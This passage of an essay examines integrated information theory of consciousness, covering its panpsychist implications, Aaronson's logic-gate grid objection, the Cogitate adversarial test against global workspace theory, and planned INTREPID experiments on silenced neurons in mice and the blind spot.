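Some of the theory's consequences sound panpsychist. Barrett and colleagues describe systems with consciousness, or something like a primitive form of it, filling all of space and time, and don't consider this a problem for the theory. A patch of matter doesn't need nerve cells or any ability to learn or behave to qualify. But these systems can't overlap, so a table needn't have an experience even if small parts of it do, and a set of units inside a larger complex has no experience of its own.

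That last point is awkward for Russellian panpsychists, who hold that experience is the nature behind charge and mass. An electron keeps its charge when it becomes part of a brain, but on Tononi's theory it would then have no experience of its own. Mørch thinks combining the two views could appeal to panpsychists, because the rule that selects a complex could determine which tiny experiences join into a larger one. The obstacle she identifies is that the rule may select units as large as whole nerve cells, while Russellian panpsychists look for experience behind the most basic physical properties. She thinks small changes to the theory could remove this obstacle.

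Tononi's group is less interested in that reconciliation. Albantakis and colleagues aim to describe everything physical by its causes and effects, down to the smallest units, and they expect this to leave "neither room nor need" for intrinsic properties. A Russellian monist would say that they have described what things do and left out what does it. In 2019, before he co-wrote the recent papers, Grasso argued that the theory fits better with the view that all basic properties are powers to affect other things. He thought this an advantage because, if an experience just is a certain set of powers, swapping one quality for another would always change something the system does, which would rule out the case of the man whose coffee tastes of honey.

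However, Hendren and colleagues also say that experience is primary both in what exists and in what we know, and that we infer physical existence from within experience. So they aren't physicalists of the usual kind either. Like Pearce, they treat physics as a description of a world in which experience comes first. But Pearce expects the qualities to exceed any description, while Tononi's group holds that the structure captures them completely.

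### Aaronson's grids

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough flat grid of identical logic gates, each wired only to its neighbours, would have more integrated information than a human brain. The grid might do nothing intelligent, and every gate could be off. Aaronson took the theory to imply that such a grid would be more conscious than any person, and he thought this absurd enough to refute the theory.

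Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. He answered that someone staring at a blank wall has a rich experience of empty space without doing anything that requires intelligence, and that the brain areas he thinks are responsible for this experience are grids.

Aaronson thinks that any theory of consciousness has to agree with our intuitions about the clearest cases, as a theory of heat has to agree that boiling water is hotter than ice. Tononi thinks that our intuitions about grids are worthless, since nobody has ever been a grid, and that a theory confirmed in people should correct them. His reply would be strong if experiments had confirmed that grids produce the feeling of space in people. Without that evidence, his account of space is coherent but unconfirmed, and it has the very surprising consequence that a grid can be conscious.

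Barrett and colleagues soften the consequence a little by denying that a higher Φ has to mean more consciousness in every sense, and they suggest using several measures instead of one. Hendren and colleagues note a related limit: Φ adds up distinctions and relations regardless of their variety, so an experience of pure empty space could have the same Φ as one full of colours, sounds and thoughts. Neither point changes the theory's implication that the grid has an experience.

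### Tests of where and when

Most of the evidence bears on whether a person is conscious at all. Researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and record the electrical response at the scalp. In conscious people the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and stereotyped. Doctors have used a score based on this test to assess brain-injured patients who can't respond. Tononi's theory led researchers to the test, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the results also fit weaker versions of the theory and, arguably, its rivals. The theory also gives a reason why damage to the cerebellum, which has far more nerve cells than the cortex, doesn't remove consciousness. The cerebellum's circuits are largely separate and one-way, so they can't form a large complex.

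The largest direct test compared the theory with global neuronal workspace theory, which says that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it, especially through the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead. Tononi's theory places the complex mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance with a neutral consortium, Cogitate, on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results for 256 participants in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Of these, 120 had MRI scans, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

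The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown in one of three orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for particular targets, so the researchers could also study pictures that were irrelevant to the task.

| Prediction from Tononi's theory | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Activity at the back of the cortex carries the contents of experience, and adding prefrontal activity doesn't help | Recordings from the back distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy, against about 70% for prefrontal ones. Adding prefrontal recordings didn't improve the results |
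| Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | Activity tracked the picture's duration at 25 of 657 electrodes. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second |
| Early visual areas stay synchronised with areas for faces and objects, at high frequencies | Synchrony was brief, lasting less than 0.75 seconds, and at low frequencies |

A prediction of the rival theory also failed. The theory's supporters expected a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern.

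Ferrante and colleagues count the missing synchrony as the most direct challenge to Tononi's theory. Synchrony is also the most distinctive of the three predictions, since several other theories place experience at the back of the cortex. The challenge isn't decisive, because few electrodes were in the early visual areas (12 in one follow-up analysis, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex). The fading of information about orientation is also a difficulty, because a face turned to the left still looks that way for as long as it stays on the screen.

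None of this tests whether quality is structure. Nobody calculated a Φ-structure, and Tononi's group chose the back of the cortex partly on anatomical grounds. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that a theory's supporters could respond to bad results by changing their view of where in the brain the theory applies. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a similar comparison in monkeys and mice, in which the researchers will also manipulate prefrontal activity. That should give better evidence about causes, but the evidence will still be about location and timing.

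The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen have lost patience with such contests. In October 2026 they published a paper concluding that grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful, as Highfield (2026) recounts in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*

### Tests of structure without activity

A collaboration called INTREPID has designed experiments closer to the central claim. It compares Tononi's theory with two others, both of which treat perception as the brain's attempt to predict its sensory input. Neurorepresentationalism holds that experience arises when the brain builds a rich model of its surroundings from several senses. Active inference, championed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, emphasises choosing actions that reduce uncertainty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes one of the INTREPID experiments, which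 tests that emphasis by comparing people who move their eyes with people who don't. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) explain how the contrasting predictions bear on each theory's core and on its dispensable parts in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*.

One striking prediction of the theory is that *inactivating* nerve cells that were already *inactive* should change what a person or an animal experiences. The row of three lamps shows why. If the middle lamp is off but working, it still belongs to the network, because its being off helps to determine what its neighbours do next, and all six distinctions remain. If it is disabled so that nothing could switch it on, the left and right lamps lose their only link, and just two unconnected distinctions remain. The middle lamp looks the same to an observer in both cases, but on Tononi's theory, what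 had been a short line of space has broken up.

Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, describe how to test this in mice. Two striped patches appear for a fifth of a second, one on each side, and the mouse has to lick a left or right spout depending on where the midpoint between them lies. The mice carry a light-sensitive protein that makes it possible to switch off nerve cells by shining light on them. During the trial, the researchers will switch off only the parts of the left primary visual cortex that aren't responding to the patches.

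They will do this at three levels of background activity, from cells that fire almost never to cells that fire enough to influence other areas. In a pilot study with two mice, a plain grey screen brought background firing so low that the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish it from zero. The theories disagree most clearly at this level:

- On Tononi's theory, the mouse should lose its sense of where things are on the right side, even though the cells that respond to the patch still work.
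- On neurorepresentationalism, nothing should happen, because cells that send no signals contribute nothing. Switching off cells with normal background activity should disrupt perception.
- On active inference, the mouse might respond faster or slower, or more or less accurately, but it shouldn't neglect one side.

The researchers expect the mice to choose correctly about 70% of the time, and have planned for accuracy to fall below 30% if Tononi is right. They will use at least four mice and stop at 21 sessions for each level of activity if the evidence is still unclear. Data collection had just begun when they published the plan.

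Grasso and colleagues state the reverse prediction in their 2026 paper: silencing inactive units while leaving them able to fire should alter the experience of space, and inactivating them so that they can't fire should not. This conflicts with the protocol that Tononi co-wrote, which is the version that follows from the lamp example. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, since a cell that can't fire is the one that no longer takes or makes a difference.

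A second experiment uses the blind spot, the gap in each eye's field of view caused by the lack of receptors where the optic nerve leaves the eye. When only one eye is in use, the part of the visual cortex that corresponds to its blind spot gets no direct input. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart et al., 2026) describes planned tasks in which people will judge the distance between two dots, the size of circles and the curvature of a moving path, with 32 participants for each task. Red and green glasses will let the researchers show the shapes to one eye at a time and compare the eye whose blind spot lies in that place with the other eye.

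Tononi's theory suggests that there should seem to be less space across the blind spot, because the wiring there is different and less of the cortex corresponds to the region. Active inference implies that people's judgements will be less precise but correct on average, and neurorepresentationalism allows at most a modest distortion. Two earlier studies are a possible problem for Tononi's prediction, since they found distortions too small to suggest that the brain stitches the edges of the blind spot together. Abbatecola and colleagues hope to improve on those studies by keeping the shapes more than one degree away from the blind spot, so that the way the brain fills it in affects the answers less. The collaboration published this plan in January 2026, while it was still collecting data.

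These two experiments bear on whether quality is identical to structure because they separate the structure from the activity. If the mice behave normally when their silent cells can't fire, and distances across the blind spot look the same as elsewhere, then a large change in the Φ-structure will have made no difference to what the animal or person perceives. That would be strong evidence against Tononi's account of space.

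If the mice neglect one side, functionalists will find the result hard to explain, because cells that send no signals play no obvious part in what the brain does. They would first want to check that the light had not affected the working cells and that the mice had lost an experience of space, not merely the ability to use it. But a dualist who thinks a law of nature gives each Φ-structure its own experience would expect the same licks.
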